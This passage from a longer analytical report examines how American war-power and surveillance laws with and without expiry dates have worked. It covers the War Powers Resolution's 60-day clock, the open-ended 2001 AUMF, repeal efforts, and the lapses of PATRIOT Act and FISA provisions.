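A member who knew about the limit could also have known about section 8(a)(1) and voted to keep pilots supplied, believing that the vote did not authorize the war. Three weeks earlier, the House had declined to approve the same air campaign in a direct vote. The bill also paid for hurricane relief and general military readiness, so a vote for it was hardly a clear vote on Kosovo. Congress had written section 8(a)(1) to prevent funding votes from being read as authorization. If the opinion is right, members who want to fund troops without approving a war have to add a disclaimer to the bill. Anderson notes that Congress has recently done this.

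Because of the opinion, Clinton did not have to claim that he could ignore the limit. The lawyers wrote that they did not need to consider constitutional arguments, although Clinton regarded the resolution as constitutionally defective. He also did not ask for the 30-day extension, which was only for withdrawing troops, and he was trying to win the war. The extension would have run to June 24, past the end of the bombing.

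### Yemen and the 2019 veto

From 2015 the United States helped a Saudi-led coalition fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that had seized much of Yemen. It refueled coalition aircraft in flight and shared intelligence. No president reported this help as hostilities, so the clock never started.

Members who opposed the war used the fast-track procedure of 1983 instead. Their joint resolution ordered the president to end American involvement and counted refueling aircraft on missions in the Yemeni war as hostilities. It passed the Senate on March 13, 2019 and the House on April 4, and President Trump vetoed it on April 16, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump War Powers Veto Survives Override* (2019). In the veto message published by the White House, Trump denied that any of the support had brought American personnel into hostilities. He also objected to making military engagements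 "adhere to arbitrary timelines". The Senate failed to override the veto, and failed again the following year after he vetoed a similar resolution on Iran.

Roll Call reported that the Pentagon had already suspended the refueling voluntarily the previous fall, and that the resolution would have made the halt permanent. Pressure from Congress may well have contributed, since members had been pushing for a vote for months. But the suspension also came weeks after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, when the administration had other reasons to distance itself from the Saudi campaign.

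### Biden's separate reports

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Iranian-backed militias stepped up their attacks on American troops in Iraq and Syria, and President Biden ordered air strikes in return. He sent Congress eight 48-hour reports on these strikes between October 27 and February 4, 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Recent U.S. Airstrikes in the Middle East* (2024) lists them with the legal authority he claimed in each. He relied only on his constitutional powers in the first five, which ran through December 27.

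Counted from the first report, the 60 days ended on December 26. On January 5, Biden began also citing two statutes, the 2001 authorization against terrorism and the 2002 authorization for the war in Iraq. His administration argued that a statute permitting a military mission also permits the troops on that mission to defend themselves, even against a group that Congress did not have in mind. The Research Service suggests that he may have changed his legal basis because the fighting looked likely to outlast the 60-day limit. The timing fits that explanation, but Biden would not have needed the change if he thought each strike had its own 60-day clock.

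Biden's reports made it hard to defend a separate clock for each strike. He described the strikes as "discrete", but also described a series of attacks on Americans and continuing threats of more. As in the Tanker War, hostilities surely remained imminent between exchanges of fire.

In Yemen the gap between reports and fighting was wider. The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea, and from January 2024 American and British forces struck their launch sites, radars and stores. In some weeks American forces hit Houthi targets daily. Biden sent four reports, on January 12, January 24, February 5 and February 26, and claimed only constitutional authority. The strikes continued after March 12, sixty days from the first report. Finucane calls this separate reporting "salami slicing" and also criticized Reagan's separate reports.

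### Why no court has enforced the limit

Judges have dismissed these cases without deciding whether the president broke the law, relying on three doctrines about when a federal court may hear a case.

Under the political question doctrine, courts decline to decide matters that the Constitution commits to Congress and the president, or that judges have no workable standard for deciding. In *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982), members of Congress argued that American military advisers in El Salvador had entered hostilities and that Reagan owed Congress a report. Judge Joyce Hens Green dismissed the suit because she would have had to establish what was happening in a foreign war, which she thought Congress was better equipped to do. She left open whether a court could rule if Congress itself had found that a report was due and the president still refused to submit one.

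Green wrote, in a passage the Office of Legal Counsel later quoted, that the 60-day limit was meant to put the burden on the president, so that "congressional silence" would not justify a war. Yet she would not let a court intervene until Congress had spoken. The judge in *Lowry v. Reagan*, the 1987 suit over the Tanker War, took the same approach, holding that the members' dispute was "primarily with fellow legislators", who had failed to pass any of the resolutions that would have invoked the law. Section 5(b) requires the fighting to stop when a divided Congress fails to authorize it, but the courts treated that division as a reason to end the case.

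Under the ripeness doctrine, a court will not rule on a dispute that may never fully develop. In November 1990, with hundreds of thousands of American troops gathering near Iraqi-occupied Kuwait, Representative Ron Dellums and 44 other Democrats asked a court to bar an attack without authorization from Congress. Their suit, *Dellums v. Bush*, relied on the constitutional power to declare war, since no War Powers clock had run. Judge Harold Greene rejected the administration's broadest claims of presidential power, but he held that the case was not ripe because a majority of Congress had not asked for relief and Bush had not clearly committed to attacking. A month later both chambers authorized the war.

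To have standing to sue, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete, personal injury that the disputed conduct caused and that a court can remedy. This rule ended *Campbell v. Clinton*, the closest thing to a clean test of the clock. Representative Tom Campbell, a California Republican, sued over Kosovo on April 30, 1999, and 31 members of Congress eventually joined the case. Clinton had filed his report, Congress had passed no explicit authorization, and day 60 passed while the case was pending. A district judge dismissed the case on June 8, an appeals court upheld the dismissal in February 2000, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it that October.

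The appeals court reasoned that an individual member cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole. A narrow exception covers members whose votes the executive has nullified, but it did not apply because Congress could still have banned the campaign, cut off its funds or impeached the president. That answer is of limited help to Congress, because Clinton could have vetoed a ban. The three judges also disagreed about whether anyone could bring such a case. Laurence Silberman thought courts had no standard for deciding when hostilities exist, while David Tatel thought they could decide it.

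Soldiers have a better claim to standing, since they may be killed. Courts let service members challenge their orders during the Vietnam War, and in 1990 a judge found that a soldier being sent to the Gulf had standing, but dismissed the case on other grounds. In *Smith v. Obama* (2016), Captain Nathan Smith, an army intelligence officer in Kuwait, argued that the war against the Islamic State had passed the 60-day limit without authorization. He supported the war and based his claim on his oath to defend the Constitution. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly held that this was not enough for standing. As Anderson points out, she found the older rulings for soldiers in danger "logical and persuasive", so Smith might have done better if he had relied on the risk to his life.

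Few soldiers are likely to sue. The army can reassign a plaintiff and so remove the injury the suit depends on, and volunteers, unlike the conscripts of the Vietnam years, have careers to protect.

*Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012) may have weakened one of these barriers. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace in their passports, and the State Department refused to follow it. Lower courts called the dispute a political question. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that judges ordinarily decide whether a statute applies and whether it is constitutional, even in foreign affairs. Anderson argues that the ruling may take cases about the 60-day limit out of the political question doctrine, because they also concern a president who allegedly disobeyed a statute.

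The comparison is imperfect because nobody in *Zivotofsky* disputed the facts, whereas a judge enforcing the clock might have to decide whether hostilities were under way, which Green declined to do in 1982. Kollar-Kotelly considered *Zivotofsky* in 2016 and still held that Smith had raised political questions. If a president admitted that hostilities had begun and were continuing, a judge would have much less fact-finding to do. Someone would still need standing to sue, a requirement that *Zivotofsky* did not change.

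### Whether the clock shortens operations

The 60-day limit could change presidents' behavior even if no court enforces it, so the remaining question is whether it makes operations end sooner. The best data come from New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security, which has coded every unclassified 48-hour report. In *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, Bridgeman (2020) counted 105 such reports through 2019, of which only 38 concerned hostilities or imminent hostilities. Most of the others covered troops who entered a country equipped for combat or reinforced those already there. In 97 of the 105, the president relied on his constitutional authority alone.

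Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* uses a more recent version of the data. It identifies nearly 40 reports of hostilities in which the president's stated purpose was to respond to a threat, protect Americans or their property, or rescue someone. Thirty of the reported operations ended within one or two days, before the report was due. Congress had authorized or soon authorized several of the others, including both wars with Iraq and the war in Afghanistan, and the executive later claimed existing authority for the campaign against the Islamic State. The rest were a handful of longer unauthorized operations in Panama, Yemen and Iran.

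Those 30 short operations don't show that the clock works. A rescue takes only a day or two anyway, so a 60-day limit puts little pressure on it. The count also treats each report as an operation. Reagan's six reports on the Tanker War are in the Reiss Center's category of responses to threats, so a conflict that lasted ten months can appear in the data as several brief ones. Splitting a war into more reports therefore makes the law appear to work better. The data also omit operations that presidents never reported, such as most of the no-fly-zone strikes, and any that a president decided against because of the limit. Just Security concludes more modestly from the figures that presidents acting in real self-defense rarely need 60 days, and that Congress could therefore safely give them fewer.

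Presidents who still had a reason to fight at day 60, as in Somalia and Kosovo, kept fighting. If the limit mattered, some operations should have ended shortly before then, and two possibly fit. Reagan had his combat troops out of Grenada within the period. On February 13, 1990, 55 days after the invasion of Panama began, George H. W. Bush withdrew the last of the combat forces he had sent there. But Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, had surrendered on January 3, so those forces had little left to do.

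In *After the Rubicon* (2010), the political scientist Douglas Kriner used statistical models and close studies of Lebanon in the 1980s and the Iraq war to examine how Congress influences the length of American military interventions. Interventions tended to be shorter when the opposition party held more seats, and when members held critical hearings or tried to restrict the mission by law during the fighting. Such efforts could matter even if the bills failed, because they made it politically harder to continue, partly by turning public opinion, and signaled to the enemy that American support was weakening.

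Kriner's evidence is stronger than a count of short operations because he compared interventions under different political conditions. Cause and effect are still hard to separate, since members of Congress are most likely to attack a war that is going badly, and a president may want to leave such a war anyway. Because his findings are about opposition in Congress, they support the 60-day limit only to the extent that it increases that opposition.

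Jasmine Farrier, a political scientist who studies Congress, doubts that the War Powers clock does much. In Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026), she calls day 60 a "toothless milestone", citing the president's veto and the courts' reluctance to intervene. Ruhl (2026) similarly concludes in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that the War Powers Resolution has worked mainly as a minimal framework for reporting.

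Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, agrees that presidents have read the law opportunistically and that courts will not enforce it. But he argues in Executive Functions that it has had some effect at the margins of many conflicts. He cites Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor, who thinks the clock and the fast-track votes help with a collective action problem, in which members of Congress who dislike a war would each prefer that someone else take the risk of opposing it. The legal deadline gives them a common moment to act and a respectable reason to do it, and a forced vote makes it harder for them to avoid taking a position.

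The Kosovo case partly supports both sides. Representative Jim Leach told the House on April 28 that the War Powers Resolution had made that day's votes necessary, and that without it party leaders would probably have been happy to avoid them. So the law produced a debate four weeks before the limit and put every member on record. The members then split evenly over the bombing, funded it three weeks later, and let the 60-day limit pass.

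## 2001 to 2026: the authorization against terrorism that has no end date

The 60-day limit applies only to fighting that Congress has not authorized. Since September 2001 presidents have had an authorization with no end date, and they have extended it to new enemies without asking Congress to vote again. As the executive branch reads that law, the long campaigns in Afghanistan and Syria had no time limit.

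### What Congress authorized

The U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) grants power in a single sentence. It allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organizations or persons "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks of September 11, 2001, or harbored those who did. The force must be aimed at preventing future terrorism against the United States by the same nations, organizations or persons. The sentence does not name al-Qaeda, Afghanistan or any other enemy or place.

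Congress passed the law on September 14, by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, cast the only vote against it and warned of an open-ended war. Congress had rejected a broader White House draft, which would have covered future terrorism and aggression by anyone. According to Goldsmith's *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (2026), many members believed they were authorizing force only against those with an actual connection to September 11. They relied on that requirement to limit the war, but let the president decide who met it. They set no end date, although six weeks later Congress set one for several surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act.

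Section 2(b) of the 2001 AUMF declares the AUMF to be the specific authorization required by section 5(b) of the War Powers Resolution. The 60-day clock therefore doesn't apply to any fighting the AUMF covers, however long it lasts, though the president must still file reports. A president who decides that the AUMF covers a new group also exempts fighting that group from the clock. President Biden did this in January 2024, when he began citing the AUMF for strikes on Iranian-backed militias shortly after day 60.

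### From al-Qaeda to the Islamic State

The phrase "associated forces", which presidents have used to add most of the later enemies, is not in the 2001 law. Government lawyers borrowed the idea from the law of war, under which a country may fight those who join its enemy. Weed (2018) explains in *Presidential References to the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that officials before 2014 said an associated force had to be coordinating and cooperating with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and that sharing their ideology or goals was not enough. Congress used the phrase in a detention law in December 2011 but left the 2001 wording unchanged.

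The analogy with ordinary war is reasonable but limited. Everyone can see when a state enters a war, but outsiders often can't tell whether a militant group is cooperating with al-Qaeda, and the government keeps its full list of covered groups classified.

The definition was much harder to apply to the Islamic State. President Obama began bombing the group in Iraq on August 8, 2014, and at first relied only on his constitutional powers. The 60 days would have ended on October 7. In September his administration announced that the 2001 AUMF covered the campaign, and also cited the 2002 authorization for the Iraq war. But al-Qaeda had disowned the Islamic State that February, and the two groups were fighting each other in Syria.

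Weed sets out the administration's argument, which Obama published in full in December 2016. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which became the Islamic State, had been part of al-Qaeda or an associated force since 2004, and American forces had fought it under the AUMF since then. The administration argued that the group's break with al-Qaeda did not end the president's authority, because the group kept fighting the United States and its allies. It added that Congress had specifically funded the campaign, much as Clinton's lawyers had argued over Kosovo.

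The argument makes some sense, since otherwise an enemy could escape an authorization by changing its name or quarreling with its allies. But it also means that a group that comes under the AUMF by joining al-Qaeda stays under it even after leaving. The connection to September 11 is also remote, because the Islamic State's predecessor joined al-Qaeda three years after the attacks. No court has ruled on the argument. Captain Smith's lawsuit raised it in 2016, but the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether it was correct.

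In late 2016 the administration also concluded that the AUMF covered al-Shabaab, a Somali group founded several years after September 11. Bradley and Goldsmith (2017) point out in *Obama's AUMF Legacy* that by then Osama bin Laden was dead and the United States had captured, killed or driven underground al-Qaeda's other senior leaders of 2001.

The authorization's geographical reach also grew. The Congressional Research Service's *2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* traces the use of force from Afghanistan to Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia, Libya and Syria. *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that a 2021 Brown University study found presidents had cited the law for activities in at least 22 countries, and it lists strikes on the Islamic State in Nigeria among the law's recent uses.

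The 22 countries include some where U.S. forces were not at war. Early reports to Congress that mentioned the AUMF also covered military training in Georgia and the Philippines and a deployment to Djibouti. Weed found that presidents relied mainly on their constitutional powers in these reports, and directly on the AUMF in only a few cases. In his first two reports, President Bush cited the law only as a sign that Congress supported him. It is therefore hard to know how many of these operations would have stopped if the AUMF had expired.

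The law professor Steve Vladeck, in *Bonus 99 Justice Breyer and the AUMF*, calls this growth a "rather stunning drift of war powers" to the executive, to which Congress acquiesced by leaving the text unchanged. An end date would have made acquiescence harder, because a president who wanted to keep fighting the Islamic State would have needed Congress to vote to renew the authority.

### Detention at Guantánamo

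Courts have ruled on the AUMF mostly in cases about prisoners, whose detention is plainly a personal injury. Members of Congress who sued over the 60-day clock could not show such an injury.

The 2001 law does not mention detention. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the case of an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, a majority of the Supreme Court accepted that Congress had authorized his detention. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, reasoned that holding captured fighters is a normal part of war and that "necessary and appropriate force" therefore includes it. The government could hold such fighters while the conflict lasted, but a citizen was entitled to contest the grounds before a neutral decision-maker. O'Connor warned that this understanding might no longer hold if the conflict proved entirely unlike earlier wars.

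The Court struck down the president's first military tribunals in 2006, and in 2008 it held that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge their detention in federal court. It did not set a time limit on detention.

Moath al-Alwi, a Yemeni whom the United States had held at Guantánamo since 2002, asked the courts to limit his detention. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2018 because the AUMF allowed his detention for as long as hostilities continued. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2019, though Justice Stephen Breyer wrote separately that it was past time to decide whether the law allowed a detention that could last for the rest of al-Alwi's life. In January 2025, the executive chose to release him and transferred him to Oman with ten other Yemenis, leaving 15 of the roughly 780 prisoners ever held at Guantánamo. In his 23 years there, no statute had required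 Congress to vote on whether the war should continue.

### The emergency that ends every year

On the day Congress passed the AUMF, Bush also declared a national emergency over the attacks, which expanded his power to call up reservists and the National Guard. Unlike the AUMF, this emergency has an end date. Under the National Emergencies Act, it ends each year unless the president renews it by giving notice in the 90 days before the anniversary, as a presidential letter in the American Presidency Project archive explains.

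Bush and every president since have sent the notice. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency for the twenty-fifth time (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). He said he did so because "the terrorist threat continues", the same words he had used in the previous year's notice (Federal Register, 2025, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks*).

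The older emergency over Iran has a similar history. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), dated November 3, Trump explained that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". He did not mention there the war the two countries had fought that year.

Presidents do sometimes end an emergency. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists one over Panama that ended in April 1990 and one over Iraq that ended in July 2004. By then, the ruler each emergency targeted had fallen. The president revoked each one within four days of its anniversary, so the yearly deadline may at least have prompted someone to check whether the emergency was still needed.

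Congress has little part in this. The act requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but for decades neither did. Congress can end an emergency only by a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 it voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto.

The national emergency and the AUMF date from the same week in September 2001, and both are still in force, although the emergency expires each year unless the president renews it and the AUMF has no end date. If Congress had let the president renew the AUMF each year in the same way, presidents would almost certainly have signed the notice every September. An end date would have put pressure on them only if Congress had to approve the renewal.

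### The proposals

In a speech in May 2013, Obama said he wanted to refine and ultimately repeal the AUMF. Since then, members of Congress have proposed several ways to end it, but all have failed or stalled.

| Year | Proposal | When the 2001 AUMF would end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Adam Schiff's bill and spending amendment | At the end of 2014 | The House rejected the amendment, 185 to 236 |
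| 2015 | Obama's draft authorization against the Islamic State | No date; only the new authorization would expire, after three years | Neither chamber voted on it |
| 2017 | Barbara Lee's repeal amendment | 240 days after enactment | A House committee adopted it, and party leaders removed it |
| 2017 | Rand Paul's repeal amendment | Six months after enactment | The Senate shelved it, 61 to 36 |
| 2018 | Bob Corker and Tim Kaine's replacement | On enactment; its replacement would have no end date | A Senate committee held a hearing but did not vote |
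| 2025 | Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie's repeal bill | By repeal | The bill has stayed in committee |

Schiff, a California Democrat, chose the end of 2014 because Obama planned to finish the combat mission in Afghanistan then. His bill would have repealed the AUMF, while his amendment to the defense spending bill would have cut off money for operations under it. He tried again in May 2014 with an end date a year after enactment and lost 191 to 233. Obama began bombing the Islamic State less than three months later.

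In February 2015, Obama sent Congress a draft of his own that would have authorized force against the Islamic State for three years and ruled out "enduring offensive ground combat operations". The time limit would have brought the question back to Congress early in the next president's term, so that a new president would have to ask for authority instead of inheriting it. Obama said the limit was not a timetable for finishing the war.

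But Obama's draft left the 2001 AUMF in force, and his lawyers already held that the older law covered the same enemy. When the draft authorization's three years were up, the next president could have gone back to citing the 2001 law. Many Republicans thought the draft's limits on ground troops were too strict, while many Democrats thought they were too vague and also wanted an end date on the 2001 law. Neither side had much reason to compromise, because the administration could continue the war under the older law whether or not Congress passed the draft.

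Lee's amendment came closest to forcing Congress to decide whether to replace the authorization. In June 2017 the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee adopted it by voice vote, and some members applauded. Its 240-day delay would have given Congress about eight months to write a replacement before the old authority lapsed. Speaker Paul Ryan said a spending bill was the wrong place for such a change, and in July Republican leaders removed the amendment before the full House could vote on it.

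Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did get a vote in the Senate that September. The 36 senators who supported him were far short of a majority for repeal. Even if the AUMF had been about to expire, they would have been five short of the 41 needed to block a renewal by filibuster. Some of the 61 who opposed him, including Corker, wanted to rewrite the law, so a renewal would probably have passed with different terms.

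Corker, a Tennessee Republican, and Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, tried to write those terms. Their 2018 bill would have named al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and five associated groups. The president could have added groups or countries by notifying Congress, which would have had 60 days to reject the change under fast-track rules. Every four years, starting in January 2022, the president would have proposed whether to repeal, change or keep the authorization, and Congress would have had 60 days to act.

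If Congress failed to act in that time, the authority would have continued. The president could have vetoed a repeal, and 34 senators could have sustained the veto, as under the 2001 law. The bill would have given the public more information about who the enemies were and guaranteed a regular debate, but the president would not have had to win a vote to keep the authority. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, proposed an alternative that would have expired after three years, but his bill did not advance either.

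Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, and Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced the *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress on December 16, 2025. Three Democrats and three Republicans backed it at the start. Despite its name, the bill is a repeal, as its official title makes clear. In Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025), Jayapal linked the bill to Trump's threat to use force in Nigeria. American forces struck Islamic State targets there on December 25.

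In June 2026 Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, drafted an amendment that would require future authorizations to have an end date (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would not change the 2001 AUMF, and it could not reliably bind a later Congress, for the reason Clinton's lawyers gave over Kosovo. Like the War Powers Resolution's clause about spending laws, it might still change what members expect, because anyone who wanted an open-ended war would have to say so.

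### The arguments over an end date

Supporters of a sunset clause want Congress to reconsider a decision it made in three days, when it knew little about the enemy. Gersen thinks temporary laws are best suited to this situation. Goldsmith told the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that presidents had used the 2001 and 2002 authorizations for military actions with little if any connection to what Congress had in mind. The Office of Rep. Jayapal's *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025) says the authority needs updating to fit current threats and specify where the executive may fight. Others would rather end it outright. Dixon's *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2026) argues that successive administrations have stretched the law beyond any reasonable interpretation to fight a worldwide war.

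Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, gave the main argument against a time limit in October 2017. He told senators that nobody could put a firm timeline on a conflict with an adaptive enemy, who would hope the Americans lacked the will to keep fighting. He said repealing the authorization without replacing it would signal to friends and enemies that the United States was backing away. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson also opposed an end date. That summer Kay Granger, the Texas Republican who led the House subcommittee on defense spending, had said Lee's amendment would cripple counterterrorism operations.

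This resembles Nixon's 1973 objection, and the history of the war in Afghanistan weakens it. The AUMF never had an end date, yet in February 2020 the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw by May 2021. The Taliban could plan around that date even though Congress had not set it. An enemy can also follow American elections and opinion polls, and a solid vote to renew might discourage it more than a 2001 law that few current members voted for. Mattis's warning about a sudden lapse is harder to dismiss. If Congress let the authority expire through delay when most members supported the war, allies and commanders would face confusion for no benefit.

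The detention problem is narrower. Since 2009 the Justice Department has relied on the AUMF in court to defend the Guantánamo detentions. If the law expired, prisoners would argue that Congress had withdrawn the authority to hold them, and perhaps that the war itself was over. Congress could preserve that authority with a grandfather clause for people already in custody, without letting the president start new campaigns. Such a clause would also let the government keep holding men for decades without trial, so some opponents of the AUMF would be reluctant to accept it. With only 15 prisoners left at the start of 2025, the detentions hardly justify keeping an entire war authorization, though they are a reason to draft the sunset carefully.

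An end date would probably not have stopped the main campaigns. Majorities in Congress repeatedly funded the wars in Afghanistan and against the Islamic State, and most of those members would presumably have voted to renew the authority. More likely, Congress would have had to name the Islamic State, decide whether to include Somalia, and defend those choices to voters. Or Congress might have renewed the original sentence unchanged every few years, as critics of sunset clauses expect.

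### Why Congress repealed the Iraq authorizations

On December 18, 2025, Trump signed the annual defense bill, which repealed the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War and the 2002 authorization for the Iraq war. Both targeted Saddam Hussein's government, which fell in 2003.

Repeal still took years. The House voted for it in 2021 and the Senate in 2023, but neither measure became law because the votes fell in different Congresses, according to JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025). In 2025 supporters put the repeal into both chambers' versions of the defense bill for the first time. The Senate agreed to it by unanimous consent, ArcaMax reported, and Trump did not comment on it publicly, although he had threatened in his first term to veto a repeal of the 2002 law.

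The repeal succeeded largely because it took little power from the executive. The first Trump administration had cited the 2002 law to justify killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, but in 2021 the Biden administration told Congress that no current operation depended on it alone. The article in Task & Purpose, a military news site, predicted that the repeal would not change presidents' ability to send troops into combat while the much broader 2001 law remained. Presidents still wanted that law for strikes on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda and for detentions at Guantánamo, and members of Congress who voted to repeal it risked blame for the next attack.

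Some of the same senators have since tried to repeal another unused law. *Lee, Kaine, Paul, and Merkley Introduce Bipartisan Repeal of 1957 Authorization*, from the Office of Sen. Lee, describes a bill to repeal a Cold War authorization for the Middle East that no president has ever invoked. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, said such laws "should not sit on the books forever as a blank check". The bill would not change the 2001 AUMF, which fits that description far better.

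### The AUMF after 25 years

The 2001 AUMF is still in force in December 2026. Goldsmith, a critic of how presidents have used it, thinks it no longer matters much. The United States holds few prisoners, and some of the terrorist groups have weakened. Congress has also approved and managed the fight against terrorists through other laws, and presidents have developed theories of their constitutional powers that can replace much of the authority the AUMF gives them. Bomboy notes that Trump did not cite it for the war with Iran.

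If Goldsmith is right, a president could carry out many of the same strikes without the 2001 authorization. The biggest practical change would be that the 60-day clock would apply again. That would make little difference to a single raid, but a years-long campaign like the one against the Islamic State would need a new vote or another legal argument to continue past 60 days.

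## 2001 to 2026: surveillance powers that expire unless renewed

Unlike the 2001 AUMF, some of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act had end dates. Congress has voted on renewing these and later surveillance powers more than a dozen times since 2001. It usually renewed them, often with few changes, but it let important powers lapse in 2008, 2015, 2020 and 2026.

These votes are the best American evidence of what a sunset clause does to a power the executive badly wants to keep. Surveillance is an imperfect stand-in for war, though, because a president can order air strikes without help from anyone outside the government, while intelligence agencies often need phone and internet companies to hand over data. When a surveillance law expires, those companies' lawyers have to decide whether the government's orders are still valid, and customers may sue a company that hands over data under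 an invalid order.

### The sixteen provisions of 2001

President George W. Bush's administration wanted the powers to be permanent, but some House members, including the Republican majority leader, Dick Armey, insisted on an end date. The law that Bush signed on October 26, 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to lapse at the end of 2005. Some of them let criminal investigators share wiretap information with intelligence officers. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect who keeps changing phones. Section 215, on business records, let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to order a company to hand over "any tangible things" for a terrorism or spying investigation.

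House and Senate committees held many hearings in 2005. On December 16, Senate opponents blocked the renewal, which won 52 of the 60 votes it needed. That morning the *New York Times* had revealed that Bush was letting the National Security Agency (NSA) wiretap Americans' international calls without court orders, and several senators cited the story. After two short extensions, Congress renewed the law in March 2006. It made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and extended sections 206 and 215 to the end of 2009.

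Congress therefore used its first deadline mainly to get rid of later ones. But it also added some safeguards, such as a right for companies to challenge section 215 orders, and told the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. In 2007 the inspector general reported widespread misuse. Congress could have ordered that audit at any time, but members who wanted it had more bargaining power when the administration needed a bill.

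### Section 215 and the phone records

In May 2006, two months after the renewal, the surveillance court secretly accepted a very broad reading of section 215. The government argued that almost all Americans' phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations, because analysts could not pick out the suspicious calls without the whole set. The NSA began collecting records of which numbers called each other, when, and for how long, but not what people said on the calls.

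Congress extended section 215 four more times, without important changes, before the public learned of this. The last extension, in May 2011, ran for four years. The executive had prepared a classified description of the program for members to read, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who knew about the program from his committee work, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had interpreted the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining what he meant.

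In June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which it had received from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome.

Even so, Congress did not change the law for almost two years. In July 2013 the House rejected a proposal to end the bulk collection by 217 to 205. In November 2014 a bill to replace it fell two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. While section 215 remained in force, the program's supporters only had to block such proposals to keep it going.

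The deadline of June 1, 2015 reversed this. The House passed the USA FREEDOM Act, a compromise that would end the bulk collection, by 338 to 88. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to renew section 215 unchanged, but the Senate refused even a two-month extension. Rand Paul then stalled until section 215 lapsed on June 1, along with the roving wiretap power and a 2004 "lone wolf" power, which allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a group. The next day the Senate passed the House bill by 67 to 32, and President Obama signed it.

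Under the new law, phone companies keep the records, and the government can request only those connected to a specific number or similar search term. The NSA had six months to make the change and stopped bulk collection in late November. The law also restored the three lapsed powers until December 2019.

Congress later extended that date to March 15, 2020, when section 215 lapsed again. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier. In May the Senate passed its own version with stronger protections, 80 to 16, but the Justice Department objected to the changes and President Trump threatened a veto. House leaders gave up on the bill, and Congress has not restored section 215 or the other two powers.

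This is the clearest case of a sunset clause ending a surveillance power for good, but the executive had less at stake by then. In 2019 the NSA had shut down the replacement phone-records program after repeatedly receiving data it had no right to. Trump was angry about the FBI's surveillance of one of his former campaign advisers, and the Justice Department's inspector general had found serious errors in the applications for that surveillance. Without a president willing to fight for the powers, their supporters could not put together a majority for any one version of the renewal bill.

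### Two kinds of grandfather clause

The 2020 lapse was also incomplete. A grandfather clause, in the PATRIOT Act since 2001, lets the government keep using an expired provision for any offense or foreign intelligence investigation that began before the expiration date. The clause has no time limit. An FBI investigation of a terrorist group or a foreign spy service can stay open for decades, and agents could keep seeking section 215 orders in it. For a new investigation, the FBI has to use an older, narrower law that covers the records of only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies.

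The laws on collecting foreigners' communications have a different clause, which lets existing orders run until they expire, within a year at most, but doesn't allow new ones. This clause is much stricter because the time left depends on the date of an order, not on how long an investigation stays open. It still allows considerable delay, since officials can get a new one-year order shortly before the law expires.

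### Section 702 from 2007 to 2024

After the *Times* story, Bush moved his wiretapping program under the surveillance court, which soon narrowed what it would approve. In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government direct companies to help it target people abroad without individual warrants. Democrats controlled both chambers and many of them disliked the bill, but it probably helped that the law would expire in about six months.

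Congress extended the Protect America Act once, by 15 days, and it lapsed in February 2008 because House Democrats would not accept a Senate bill that protected phone companies from lawsuits over President Bush's earlier surveillance program. Within a week, senior officials told Congress that they had lost intelligence because companies were unsure of their legal position. A day or so later, they reported that the companies had agreed to cooperate for the time being. Orders issued under the expired law would begin to expire in August. In July, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which created Section 702 and protected the phone companies from the lawsuits.

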